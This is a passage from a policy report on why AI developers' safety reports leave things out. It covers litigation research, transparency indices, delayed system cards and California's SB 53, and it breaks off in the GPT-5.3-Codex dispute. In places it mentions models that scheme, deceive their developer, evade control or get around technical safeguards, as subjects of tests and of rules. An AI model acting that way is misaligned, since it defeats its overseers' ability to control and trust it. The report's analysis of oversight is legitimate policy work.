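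Courts can also treat a failure to test as carelessness. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court compared the low price of a radio with the value of the lost cargo and found that the owner had breached its duty. A developer that skipped a cheap and well-known evaluation could face a similar argument, even if its competitors had skipped it too. If courts accepted that argument, developers could be penalized for not testing and would gain less by avoiding it.

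Enforcing any duty to disclose also depends on finding out who knew what. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can do this at least some of the time. Logs from a formal evaluation can be subpoenaed, but an engineer's unspoken doubt leaves no record.

Incentives differ under strict liability, where a company pays for the harm its product causes however careful it was. Buyers who know they will be fully compensated don't need to know the risk, so it no longer matters whether disclosure is voluntary or mandatory. The company still wants to learn the risk so that it can set a price that covers the claims. If buyers can prevent accidents by using the product carefully, the company even wants to publish bad results. This assumes that the company can pay, but Kierans and colleagues compare advanced AI to nuclear power because the damage could exceed an industry's ability to compensate.

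### What companies do when shareholders can sue

Lawsuits over AI safety statements are too recent to show how they affect system cards. The best available evidence comes from companies listed on American stock exchanges, whose managers choose whether to publish earnings forecasts. If the share price collapses after bad news, investors who bought at the higher price can bring a class action (one suit on behalf of many people) claiming that managers misled them or warned them too late.

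Skinner (1994), in *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News*, argued that managers announce bad news early to reduce the cost of investor lawsuits. He found that they warned of poor earnings far more often than they forecast good ones. A commentary in the National Law Review (2019) gives the legal argument that an early warning shortens the period for which investors can claim losses and starts the time limit for suing. It also gives the opposing view that every voluntary statement is another one a plaintiff can call false.

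Managers who have been through a lawsuit seem at first to take the second view. Rogers and Van Buskirk (2008), in *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, studied companies involved in 827 class actions over disclosure filed between 1996 and 2005. After the suits, the companies were less likely to publish an earnings forecast or to hold a conference call about their results. The forecasts they did publish had shorter horizons, were less likely to contain numbers, and gave wider ranges when they did. Their accuracy had not changed, so the managers did not seem to have become worse at predicting. They were making vaguer statements that were still truthful. Lowry (2009), in *Discussion of 'shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior'*, observed that these managers have watched opposing lawyers use the managers' past statements to try to prove wrongdoing.

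Billings and colleagues (2021), in *Does litigation change managers' beliefs*, studied forecasts of good and bad news separately. From 3,151 class actions from 2001 to 2015, they selected the 654 that accused managers of failing to disclose earnings news in time and had enough data to study. They compared the sued companies with similar companies that nobody had sued. The total number of forecasts fell, as Rogers and Van Buskirk had found, because companies issued fewer forecasts of good or neutral news. They also issued those forecasts later than before. Forecasts of bad news became more frequent and earlier, and many companies that had never published forecasts began to do so.

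This is probably partly because Billings and colleagues selected suits that punished late warnings, and such suits raise k in the formula. They also found that the sued companies became more likely to beat analysts' expectations afterwards. Some of the warnings may therefore have lowered expectations too far, and a reader who took every warning at face value would have been too pessimistic.

A 2016 model by Marinovic and Varas suggests that the threat of lawsuits over hidden bad news can make managers quieter about good news. In the model, a company's value changes over time, and bad news that managers hide may become public anyway and lead to an expensive lawsuit, so managers announce it first. Once investors expect this, they take silence as a sign that nothing has gone wrong, and managers with fairly good news can avoid the cost of publishing it.

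A version of the earlier example gives the same result. Let c be 0.2, and let the expected penalty be 0.9 for hiding a score below 0.4 and zero for hiding a better one. Developers below 0.4 publish to avoid the penalty, and those above 0.8 publish because their scores are high enough to justify the cost. The silent developers have scores between 0.4 and 0.8, so readers value them at 0.6. This is higher than the average for all developers, and a reader who assumed the worst of them would be wrong. But silence is good news only if readers are confident that a hidden bad result would be punished.

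### Risk warnings before and after they became compulsory

*Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2014) examines risk factors, like those in Anthropic's prospectus, which are closer to a safety report. In 1995 Congress protected companies from suits over predictions accompanied by "meaningful" warnings. From 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission required most listed companies to include risk factors in their annual reports. Nelson and Pritchard compared the warnings in annual reports from 1996 to 2010 between companies at high and low risk of a class action. They measured how many words the warnings contained, how much the text changed from year to year, and how hard it was to read.

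While the warnings were voluntary, companies at high risk of a lawsuit wrote more, revised more and used plainer language. Their warnings were also more informative about how volatile the shares would be in the following year. After warnings became mandatory in 2005, the low-risk companies largely caught up in revision and readability, though the high-risk companies still wrote more. The difference in how informative the two groups' warnings were was no longer statistically significant. The threat of lawsuits therefore produced better warnings, but mainly from companies that expected to need them in court.

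Courts had some influence on the quality of warnings by refusing protection to companies whose warnings stayed the same while the risks changed. This gave managers a reason to rewrite them. An earlier study by the same researchers, cited by Billings and colleagues, found that managers add cautious language when the risk of a lawsuit rises but don't remove it when the risk falls. Warnings that no longer correspond to any particular danger can therefore accumulate over the years.

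### When the law changes

Companies that are sued differ from others in many ways, so simple comparisons are hard to trust. For example, The D&O Diary's *Use of Optimistic Language in Public Disclosure Statements* (2012) describes a study in which sued companies had used more optimistic language than others. The language may have provoked the suits, or the same managers may have been both overoptimistic and careless. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by studying court rulings and state laws that made some companies easier or harder to sue and left others unaffected.

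In a 1999 case about the computer maker Silicon Graphics, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, required shareholders to present stronger evidence of wrongdoing at the start of a suit. *Securities Class Actions and Conditional Conservatism* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2022) explains that the ruling discouraged suits against companies based in the region until a 2007 Supreme Court decision effectively reversed it.

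Houston, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, compared companies affected by three legal events, including the Ninth Circuit ruling, with similar companies elsewhere. Companies published more forecasts when they expected a greater risk of being sued, and fewer when they expected less. According to CFO Dive, a news site for finance executives, companies in the Ninth Circuit had been as likely as others to publish at least one forecast a year, but became 6 per cent less likely after the ruling. Three years later they averaged 2.5 forecasts a year, compared with 3.5 elsewhere. The change came mainly from forecasts of bad news. Dong and Zhang (2019), in *Litigation Risk and Corporate Voluntary Disclosure*, studied two legal changes, one that raised the risk for Ninth Circuit companies and one that lowered it, and found that the quantity and quality of disclosure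 rose and fell with the risk.

*Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure*, by Bourveau, Lou and Wang, seems to find the opposite. It covers derivative suits, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf, usually against its own directors or managers. A number of states passed "universal demand" laws, which require shareholders to ask the board to act before they can bring such a suit. Because the states acted at different times, the researchers could compare companies under a new law with companies that were not. After the laws made suits harder to bring, companies published more forecasts and voluntary announcements, and managers wrote longer discussions of their results. The change was strongest among companies that had faced a relatively high risk of derivative suits or whose business was especially uncertain.

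The two results are consistent if the suits punish different things. Class actions over share prices often accuse managers of warning too late, so a ruling that blocks them mostly lowers k, which raises the formula's threshold for disclosure. The universal demand laws seem to have mostly lowered c. The three researchers say that an easier legal climate gives managers less reason to head off a suit by admitting bad news, but also makes forward-looking statements less risky. The two studies also measure different things, since the change in Houston's study came from bad news, while a longer discussion of results can contain any kind of information.

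This explanation is plausible, but neither study measured c and k separately, and other results fit it less well. Billings and colleagues mention a study of a different court ruling, after which companies disclosed less news, both good and bad.

The threat of lawsuits also affects how clearly companies write their disclosures. Ganguly, Ganguly and colleagues (2019), in *Shareholder Litigation Risk and Readability of Corporate Financial Disclosures*, found that reports by Ninth Circuit companies became easier to read after a ruling there unexpectedly reduced the risk of a suit. This seems to conflict with Nelson and Pritchard, who found plainer warnings among companies at high risk. Ganguly and colleagues could better isolate the effect of litigation because they observed a change in the law, but they studied financial disclosures in general, not just risk warnings. Fear of a lawsuit may lead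 a company to publish more bad news and to write it less clearly.

Companies can also reduce their litigation risk by timing their disclosures. In *Disclosure Strategies and Shareholder Litigation Risk*, Furchtgott and Partnoy examined more than 1,600 companies that announced corrections to their accounts between 2003 and 2009. Some managers released the correction together with other news, which makes it harder for shareholders to prove which announcement moved the share price. The practice seems to have been partly a response to a 2005 Supreme Court decision that required such proof. An AI developer that publishes its system card on the day it launches a model bundles the two in the same way, intentionally or not.

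This evidence applies only partly to AI safety reports. A manager who hides bad news about earnings knows it will come out within months, when the company has to publish its actual results, but a safety result can stay hidden indefinitely. The same punishment therefore gives a smaller k, and studies of earnings forecasts probably overstate how much the fear of a lawsuit would push an AI developer to admit a problem. In addition, the protection Congress created in 1995 covers predictions, whereas a test result describes something that has already happened. Many of the people an AI model could harm are not investors and will never have read the system card. In their lawsuits, the card would matter mainly as evidence of what the developer knew, which makes c more important than it is for a company forecasting its profits.

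### Whether documentation raises or lowers liability

Some AI specialists expect legal risk to discourage disclosure. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Participants asked what would protect a developer, an outside evaluator or a government body that described a way to cause harm before anyone had found a defence against it. Jackson, Raman and colleagues warn that without legal protection, these parties "may have strong reasons to suppress information" that others need to judge the risk. Several participants therefore favoured some form of safe harbour. The warning rests on expert judgement, and the paper gives no cases of suppression.

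Kierans and colleagues argue the opposite, that thorough documentation "reduces liability exposure for responsible developers" because it lets a developer prove that it took reasonable care. Their main support comes from other dangerous industries. For nuclear power, they cite research with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that good records of how a company manages risk can reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. In aviation, software makers have to document their work in a form that regulators can audit, which Kierans and colleagues say has helped innovation by making liability more predictable.

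American law caps what the nuclear industry has to pay after an accident, and aviation authorities check software against detailed standards. A nuclear operator or aircraft manufacturer that keeps good records therefore knows roughly what a court will expect and, in the nuclear case, the most it could lose. The comparison with AI is weaker because AI developers have no similar cap or certification. Kierans and colleagues recommend introducing both, so their argument fits the system they want better than the one developers face now.

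Much of the disagreement depends on what the records contain. Suppose the developer in the 30-in-100 example wrote down the result, saw that the content filter had stopped every case of help, and then applied the filter to every version of the model it sold. Its records would be its best defence. If it had instead sold some customers a version without the filter, the same records would be the best evidence against it. Kierans and colleagues use "responsible" to mean the first kind of developer. The workshop's warning concerns disclosure before a fix exists, when even a careful developer can't yet show that it has solved the problem.

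Economic theory supports Kierans and colleagues if courts judge well. Under the ordinary rule of negligence, a company is liable only if it took too little care. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, courts set the standard correctly, every company meets it, and nobody has to pay damages. Real defendants can't count on courts to judge correctly, because a risk that looked small when the developer released a model looks obvious after an accident. Winning is also expensive. Judges dismissed just over half of the 654 suits that Billings and colleagues studied, but the dismissed cases lasted an average of 683 days. A careful developer may therefore expect to win a lawsuit and still prefer not to publish statements that a plaintiff could quote.

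A company can keep thorough records without publishing them. This preserves its defence and keeps material that plaintiffs could quote out of the system card, but they can still obtain the records through discovery. Only what the company never learned or never wrote down is out of reach. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found a habit of "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Formal safety procedures continued while critical problems persisted.

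## What safety reports leave out

Researchers have scored AI developers' public documents on different subjects, from how a company collected its training data to who may halt a release, and have found large gaps every time. They could not search the developers' internal files, so they could record that a result was missing but could seldom tell why.

### Four attempts to count

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began in 2023, covers the widest range of topics. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies out of 100 by how many items on a list each had disclosed in enough detail. The items cover a model's training data and computing power, its tests, and its effects on users and the economy. The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14.

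The average had been 58 in 2024, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the items and added companies that publish little, including xAI. Some of the decline was real, though. In 2024 the developer AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were all in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid the bottom places but have little reason to aim for the top. They would have a reason if unraveling occurred, because readers would then treat every gap in disclosure as bad news. The three companies at the top sell mainly to other businesses, which may ask more questions before buying than the public does.

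In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A framework that combined the best practice on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so a typical developer could triple its score by copying what others already do. Because the scores measure only what companies promise, a company may test more thoroughly than its framework suggests, or may not keep to it.

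The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades AI companies on their conduct as well as their documents. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, under 37 indicators. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in six areas. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, Meta received a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

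The grade for "information sharing" covers more than disclosure, including whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The institute's evidence sheets are a better guide to omissions because they record what each company's documents contain. The table below condenses the sheet on dangerous-capability tests. "Scheming" means that a model secretly works against its developer's wishes.

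| Model | Biology and chemistry | Cyberattacks | Automating AI research | Scheming and misalignment | Manipulating people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported | Not mentioned |
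| Muse Spark (Meta) | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported | Not mentioned |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | Reported | Reported | Not mentioned | Reported | Reported |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | No details | A capability score only | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| V4 (DeepSeek) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Qwen 3.5 Max (Alibaba) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
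| Mistral Large 3 (Mistral) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Results described as "reported" can vary widely in detail. xAI's results for Grok 4.1 take up about three pages and Meta's for Muse Spark take up more than fifty, according to the institute's page references.

The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to The Indian Express. The firm counted a disclosure only if it gave a specific safety result for a named model, and ignored general claims that a developer had tested its models. It found such a result for 31 models, or 3.6 per cent, and only nine of those results were available by launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

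SemiAnalysis was generous about subject matter, counting a test for toxic language as much as a test for cyberattacks. The percentage may still make disclosure look worse than it is, because the 857 models probably include many small variants and specialised models, for which few developers anywhere would write a safety report. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies, so its count alone doesn't show that Chinese developers disclose less. The table above does suggest that they disclose less about flagship models, but it also shows that the French company Mistral disclosed no more than DeepSeek or Alibaba.

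All four counts record which subjects a company covers, but none classifies the wording of system cards sentence by sentence. They therefore can't show how often developers hedge or whether hedging has become more common.

### Gaps by subject

Developers disclose least about the models they use only internally. The Future of Life Institute limited its sheet on dangerous-capability tests to public releases because it found too little information about internal models. SB 53 and the European code of practice require some reporting on internal use, but Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies what developers must disclose. They suggest that developers report how long internal models work without human guidance, what share of changes to the training process a person reviews, and roughly how many employees have access to the models.

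Current disclosures give much less detail. Anthropic wrote that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". OpenAI wrote that its researchers used Codex, the company's programming agent, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex versions. Readers learn from these statements that internal use is extensive, but not how closely anyone supervised it. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may not want to publish this, because admitting that models work with little oversight could attract regulators and bad publicity.

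System cards often mention outside testers but give few details of the terms on which they worked. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 includes findings from tests of the model by the British and American governments' AI institutes and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The Future of Life Institute also looked for reviews in which outside experts had verified the results of the developer's own tests and judged whether the methods were good enough to find a problem. It found no mention of such a review for any of the nine flagship models. The panel for the institute's previous *AI Safety Index* (2025) had already complained that external reviewers were not truly independent.

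Outside testers usually get access through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, write that developers can substantially influence when these assessments happen, what they cover and what the testers publish. The public can therefore rarely tell whether a negative finding was softened or withheld. A statement such as "outside experts found no evidence of serious risk" is much weaker evidence if the experts had only two days with the model, or if the developer could veto what they published.

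Developers also often leave out test conditions. A result depends partly on elicitation, meaning how hard the testers tried to bring out everything the model can do, for example by giving it more time, better tools or more attempts. In one set of cybersecurity challenges, OpenAI counted a success if GPT-5.5 solved the problem at least once in 12 attempts, while Anthropic used single attempts for Opus 4.7 on another set. A model with a one-in-five chance of solving a problem each time it tries would score 20 per cent with one attempt and 93 per cent with 12. A reader who doesn't know the number of attempts could mistake these for the scores of two very different models.

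*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 public test results for 5,816 models. In 96.5 per cent of them, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing, such as the prompt template or the maximum length of an answer. Where both developers and outsiders had reported results, outsiders supplied 16.6 per cent of the settings and developers supplied none. These omissions matter because organisations that measure the same thing often get different scores. In about half of such cases, the scores differed by more than the paper's 5 per cent threshold.

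Reuel and colleagues covered tests of every kind, including mathematics, so their figures don't describe safety tests in particular. But publishing the prompt template for a mathematics test is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit or help anyone build a weapon, so developers may leave it out simply from habit. Some of the detail missing from safety reports may be missing for the same reason.

Tests that a developer abandoned or repeated are especially hard to detect, because a card includes only the tests its writers chose to mention. Readers can sometimes spot a change by comparing successive cards. In a human uplift trial, researchers compare how well people do at a dangerous task with and without a model's help. Anthropic ran two such trials for Opus 4.6 but none for Opus 4.7, and the Future of Life Institute found no mention of a randomised trial by OpenAI after its card for GPT-5. These trials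 are slow and expensive, and a developer that already applies its strongest safeguards may see little point in another. But readers would see the same gap if a developer ran a trial and withheld the result. It's more helpful when a developer discloses an omission, as Google did when it left two tasks out of a test of AI research ability and explained that they required internet access.

Repeated tests allow a subtler kind of selection. Suppose a model helps novices 30 per cent of the time, and a developer measures this in a trial with 20 people. Chance alone will move the result up or down by about 10 points. If the developer runs the trial five times and publishes only the lowest figure, readers will see about 18 per cent on average, even though each trial was run honestly and the figure was reported accurately. With 100 people in each trial, the lowest figure would average about 25 per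 cent. The problem is therefore worst for small studies, which are common when the participants have to be experts.

Many reports don't explain how the results led to the decision to release the model. xAI's card for Grok 4.1 gives test scores but no overall risk level. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, partly because the officer responsible for its framework judged from conversations with staff that the model couldn't replace senior researchers. That judgement may well be right, but outsiders can't repeat it. In the developers' safety frameworks, Stelling and colleagues found it unclear who has the final say. They gave all twelve developers less than 25 per cent for defining how much risk they would accept, because the thresholds often rely on words like "severe" with no way to measure them. A reader therefore can't tell which result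 would have stopped the release.

### Five cases

In 2025 several developers published their safety reports late or not at all. The best-known case is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the company released in late March and described as its most capable model yet. On 2 April Google told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that a model card was "forthcoming". *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that there was still no card a week later. Google also did not answer Nolan and Kahn's questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, although it had promised in Seoul to explain outsiders' role in its risk assessments. By July, according to the Future of Life Institute, Google had published a 17-page card, about half of it on dangerous capabilities. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had released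 Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks before publishing its card.

By 2026 Google was publishing results for all five subjects in the table, but across more than one document. Its card for Gemini 3.1 Pro refers readers to a report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro for details of the tests. Readers then have to work out which parts of the older report still apply to the newer model.

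xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without any system card, and researchers at rival companies criticised it publicly. It had also published no card for Grok 3, and the Future of Life Institute found no safety results in that model's announcement. A card for Grok 4 followed in August, so what had looked like silence turned out to be a delay. Nobody outside the company could have known that in July. xAI's later card for Grok 4.1 covers biology, cybersecurity and deception, but for the institute's 2026 index the company did not return the survey, for the first time since the index began.

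OpenAI gave a different reason for publishing no system card with GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying that it was "not a frontier model". The companies' 2023 promise to the White House covered only major releases more powerful than the best existing models, so each company could decide for itself whether a new model qualified. Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro a "Preview" and said that a detailed technical report would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available, although the public was already using the model. OpenAI did maintain a web page with safety results, which covered nine models by July 2025. The page's categories included harmful content and factual errors but not biological or cyber capabilities.

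In its card for Llama 4, also from April 2025, Meta said it had run expert-designed tests of whether the model could help malicious people plan attacks with chemical or biological weapons, but it gave no results. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) also found no details of the tests' methods or scope and no risk classification. In Dye's model, a silent developer is protected by readers' doubt about whether it has any results. Meta removed that doubt by announcing the tests, so a fully sceptical reader would have assumed that the results were bad.

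Meta's section on dangerous capabilities grew from about one page for Llama 4 to more than fifty for Muse Spark a year later. The Muse Spark report compares the model's scores with those of other models and describes the tools the model had during the tests.

Muse Spark's report also uses "cannot rule out", the most common hedge in current safety reports. Meta wrote that it could not rule out that the model, if released without safeguards, would contribute substantially to a chemical or biological attack. It rated this risk high without safeguards and "moderate or lower" with them. OpenAI used the same phrase about GPT‑5.3‑Codex, and Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether Opus 4.7 had passed the company's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

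The phrase leaves the size of the risk unclear, but it is sometimes accurate, because a written test of virology can't show whether a novice would succeed in a real laboratory. It can also let a developer skip a trial that would settle the question, since adding safeguards may be quicker. How much a reader loses depends on the rest of the report. Because Meta published the scores behind its conclusion, a specialist can judge independently how close the model came instead of having to guess.

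### Competing explanations

Fear of lawsuits is one possible reason for these gaps, but there are at least four others. Each predicts a somewhat different pattern.

| Explanation | What should be missing | What else we should see |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of lawsuits | Bad results, and admissions that a plaintiff could quote | Vaguer reports from companies that face more lawsuits |
| Dangerous details | Methods and findings in biology and cybersecurity | General conclusions still published, with details going to officials |
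| Trade secrets | Training data, computing power and internal uses of models | Similar gaps among close competitors |
| Haste | Anything that takes time to write up | The missing material published weeks or months later |
| No test | The entire result | No result ever emerging, even in court |

The need to keep dangerous details secret can't explain most of the gaps. Biology and cybersecurity are among the best-covered subjects in the institute's table, and manipulation is the worst covered. Wan and colleagues found that companies were least open about training data, computing power and how people use their models, none of which would help anyone build a weapon. Danger does justify withholding narrower details, such as exactly which steps of a laboratory procedure a model got right. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential, so they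 favour giving auditors access to private information over publishing everything.

Protecting trade secrets is a much better explanation for developers' silence about training data and computing power. But developers also have a legal reason to say little about their data, because authors and publishers have sued them for copyright infringement. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Silence about computing power is clearer evidence that developers are protecting trade secrets, since competitors could learn a lot from the figure and few lawsuits would depend on it.

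Secrecy doesn't seem to explain every omission either. For the index's second edition, in 2024, the researchers asked companies to submit their own reports instead of relying on what was already public. On average, each company released new information on 16.6 of the 100 items. The companies can't have been guarding that information very closely if they released it on request, and in many cases probably nobody had asked for it before.

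Fear of lawsuits doesn't seem to explain why some companies publish less than others, because those most exposed to American courts seem to publish the most. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over deaths that they blame on chatbots, yet both companies publish far more about their tests than DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral. Lawsuits could still have an effect, since American developers also have stronger reasons to publish, including California's reporting law. That effect may be mainly on wording, which a count of the subjects a company covers doesn't measure. Such a count would have missed most of the vagueness that Rogers and Van Buskirk found after shareholder suits.

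The change in Meta's safety reporting between Llama 4 and Muse Spark is also hard to attribute to lower legal risk, because lawsuits against AI companies multiplied during that year. California's reporting duty took effect in the same period and is a more likely cause, although Meta may have had its own reasons.

Many critics blame haste. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Nolan and Kahn that companies were "clearly releasing models too quickly" if they couldn't keep their most basic promises. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Deep Research and Grok 4 all fit this explanation, because their cards eventually appeared. In the Chinese data, 22 of the 31 results came out after launch. Haste can't explain the 813 models with no disclosure, some of which are years old. A developer might also delay a card on purpose, so that it appears after journalists lose interest.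 Checking whether late cards contain worse news than punctual ones could help separate haste from strategy, but none of the four counts included this comparison.

The hardest explanation to confirm is that a developer ran no tests, because a count of public documents cannot rule out unpublished ones. SemiAnalysis acknowledged that the Chinese companies might have tested their models privately. There is reason to think they tested some of the 813 models, since Chinese rules require security assessments before the launch of many AI services, and the results go to the authorities, not the public. However, the Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule in China that requires tests for frontier risks such as help with biological weapons, so the assessments need not include them.

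Asking developers directly helps only if they answer. Four of the nine companies in the institute's 2026 index, xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, did not respond to its survey. Even for the five that did, the institute had to assume that the official accounts were true. Counting system cards can also mislead. In early April 2025, a count would have found none for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Google said it had already finished testing the model. The card later included the results, but readers still had only Google's word that the tests had taken place before the release.

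## How regulators read gaps in safety reports

Regulators can compare a developer's account of its safety tests with what the law requires, look for missing information in documents the public never sees, and in some cases take the developer to court. Customers who doubt the account can buy a different model, but they can't demand to see the test logs. Whether regulators can act on a particular gap depends on the wording of the statute. The first public arguments over such wording have been about California's SB 53.

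### What SB 53 lets officials see

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) deals only with catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without real human supervision, or evading control. A developer can leave smaller dangers out of its reports without breaking this law.

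A large developer's framework has to cover ten topics, including how the company sets its danger thresholds, uses outside evaluators and manages risks from internal use. The company's transparency reports summarise the assessments it carried out under that framework, so the framework largely determines what counts as a gap. If a developer promises in its framework to run a trial with 100 novices and its report omits the trial, it has either skipped the trial or withheld the result, and both would be violations. A developer that promises only to "assess biological risk" can comply by summarising a written quiz. The company also explains in its framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

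The forms of incomplete disclosure described earlier fare differently under these rules.

| Form | What SB 53 requires | When the gap breaks the law |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Publication by the day of release | Whenever the report comes later |
| Redaction | A reason from a fixed list and a description of what is missing | If the redaction was not necessary for that reason |
| Silence | Summaries of assessments made under the framework | If the framework promised the assessment, or the developer made it under the framework |
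| Vagueness | No set level of detail | If the wording is materially misleading |
| Selection or falsehood | No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith |

SB 53 is stricter about redaction than about vagueness. Fear of a lawsuit is not a permitted reason to redact text, and a developer must explain its redactions, though only as far as the reason for secrecy permits. But the developer writes the summary itself, so it can leave out a damaging figure and have no redaction to justify. A developer that wants to avoid questions therefore has a reason to prefer a vague summary to a redacted one. SB 53 also does not expressly let officials inspect the unredacted original, so they would need another power, such as an investigative subpoena.

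The confidential summaries that large developers send to the Office of Emergency Services must cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a developer that made no assessment has nothing to summarise. Within the office, only staff with a specific need to know may read them. SB 53 lets officials share incident reports and employees' warnings with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but it does not list the internal-use summaries among the documents they may share.

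Officials can also hear about a gap from someone other than the developer. Members of the public can report incidents to the office. Employees who assess or manage the most serious risks can take a well-founded concern to the attorney general, and SB 53 forbids their employer to retaliate. The possibility of such reports raises k, the expected penalty for concealment.

The fine itself adds little to k. SB 53 caps it at $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher compares this with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion. A company that expected a plainly stated result to delay a major release would probably lose more by publishing it than by paying the fine. The penalty clause also covers only large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish a basic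 report and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the law sets no fine if it doesn't.

### How legislators narrowed the duties

Earlier drafts of the bill would have given officials and the public more information. *SB 53* (2025), a September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the changes that legislators made to meet opponents' objections. They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the yearly revenue that makes a developer "large" from $100 million to $500 million. Late in the process, they added the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith and the rule that certain incidents count only if they cause actual harm. They also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and moved risk assessments of internally used models from public reports into the confidential summaries.

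That last change partly conflicts with one of the arguments for the bill. The committee quotes the expert working group whose advice the bill follows. The group had compared AI developers with tobacco companies that hid internal research showing that smoking causes lung cancer. SB 53 brings some of AI developers' internal research to the state's attention, but keeps the part about internal use from the public and from independent scientists, who might be better able to judge it.

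The committee also wrote that system cards vary so much in detail that they can create a false impression that some models are safer than others. SB 53 addresses this by listing subjects that every large developer has to cover. But as the committee acknowledges, the bill doesn't prescribe any particular standards for what developers disclose about those subjects, so two cards can cover the same ones and still differ greatly in how much they reveal.

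### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, according to Gallagher. Illinois's SB 315 adds a requirement for outside auditors. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) found that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. A company therefore gains nothing by arguing that one state's definition is narrower, but an event that falls outside the definition in California also falls outside it in the other two states.

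Arnold and Llerena also object that some state laws restrict what an agency may do with reports on internal use. If a report in Illinois revealed a surprising advance in automated AI research, federal officials would probably be best placed to act on it, but they might never see it.

The European Union relies more on private reporting. Under its Code of Practice, developers send the AI Office fuller reports on their models than they publish, so the regulator may know what the public version omits. Customers and researchers might reasonably trust a thin public summary more if they believed that competent officials had read the fuller version, but they can't see what the officials asked or whether the answers satisfied them. The European reports could also help American officials fill gaps in Californian summaries. Arnold and Llerena point to an article of the EU AI Act that allows the European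 Commission and member states to share confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements.

### The GPT‑5.3‑Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT‑5.3‑Codex in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking the law by not following its own framework.

The accusation concerns one row of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The row covers models with a High level of cybersecurity ability, meaning that they remove existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. According to the column on risks, a model that can get around OpenAI's technical controls could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, undermine the company's handling of every other risk. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry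 out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. The next column lists the safeguards OpenAI requires, including safeguards "against misalignment" before large-scale internal use, to protect against a model that deceives its developer or works against it. The entry on misalignment doesn't mention autonomy.

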